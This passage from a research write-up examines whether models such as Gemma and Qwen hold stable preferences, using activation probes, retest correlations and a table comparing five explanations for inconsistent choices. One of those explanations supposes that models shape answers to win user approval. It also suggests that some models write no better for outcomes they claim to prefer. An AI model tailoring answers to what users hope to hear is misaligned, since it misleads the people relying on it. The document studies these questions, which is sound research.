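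A correlation of 0.24 is still weak. A task in the top half of the probe's ranking has about a 58% chance of also being in the top half of the sadist's. When a sadistic character was trained into Qwen instead of described in a prompt, transfer was close to zero in both directions (−0.10 and 0.05). The results don't show whether the larger model, the training or the particular character made the difference.

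The signal does support some stability. When the researchers measured Gemma's preferences again, the new utilities correlated with the old ones at 0.94, and the probe shows that something inside the model corresponds to these utilities.

But the probe can keep working while the preferences change. Under prompts that stated a liking or dislike, Gemma's utilities had a correlation of only 0.11 with its default ones, and the probe still predicted the new utilities at 0.63. Part of the way the model represents its preferences carries over between contexts, but the preferences themselves may be quite different.

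The probe's success on omitted topics shows that the model represents its liking for maths and for fiction in similar ways. It doesn't show that choices about maths predict choices about fiction, because the probe reads the model's activity on each new task, which someone looking only at past choices couldn't see.

### Comparing the explanations

Three findings from earlier sections help us compare the explanations: instability varies by topic, reasoning reduces some of it, and models can make orderly choices without working harder for the outcomes they choose.

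| Explanation | Varies by topic | Reasoning helps | Orderly choices without extra effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many characters | Where characters differ | If reasoning settles the character | If the character works equally hard for everyone |
| Training on approval | Where people want different answers | If reasoning weakens social pressure | Expected, since good work is rewarded regardless |
| No preference | Where the model has no view | If reasoning applies one rule throughout | Expected |
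| Disagreement in the text | On contested subjects | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |
| Unreliable application | Where options are close | Expected | Needs a further reason |

All five explanations predict some differences between topics, so finding such differences does little to distinguish them. The effect of reasoning supports unreliable application, but reasoning models still changed many of their verdicts on everyday disputes when the instructions changed. Unreliable application is also the explanation least able to account for the writing competition, where models wrote no better for outcomes they ranked highly. Anyone who thinks the preferences were real has to explain why they don't affect effort.

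Most of these explanations can be true together. Disagreement in the training text may give a model many characters it can play, training on approval may select one of them, and the position and surface features of the options may determine the model's choices where that character has no view. The explanations conflict over particular choices, because a model can't both lack a preference between two options and have one that it applies badly.

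Researchers could use the probe to test this by taking pairs of tasks that the model ranks differently depending on the format, and reading the signal for each task in every format. If the model has no preference, the two readings should be about equal. If it has a preference but applies it unreliably, the same task should have the higher reading in every format, and reasoning should bring the model's choices into line with the readings. If the prompt changes the character the model plays, the readings should change too, and for many tasks at once. Adding a sentence about what the user hopes to hear would show how much the readings depend on approval. Gemma would be the better model to start with, because the signal has been shown to affect its choices.

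Distinguishing several rankings from one noisy ranking requires a different design, because researchers can't tell from a single choice which ranking produced it. They could let the model write a short opening passage on a neutral subject, copy the conversation at that point, and ask a different question in each copy. The model can't see its answers in the other copies, so it can't use them to stay consistent. Suppose it picks A over B half the time and C over D half the time. If the passage settles which of two rankings is active, and one puts A and C first while the other puts B and D first, the answers from two copies will always match (A with C, or B with D). If the cause is independent noise, they will match only half the time.
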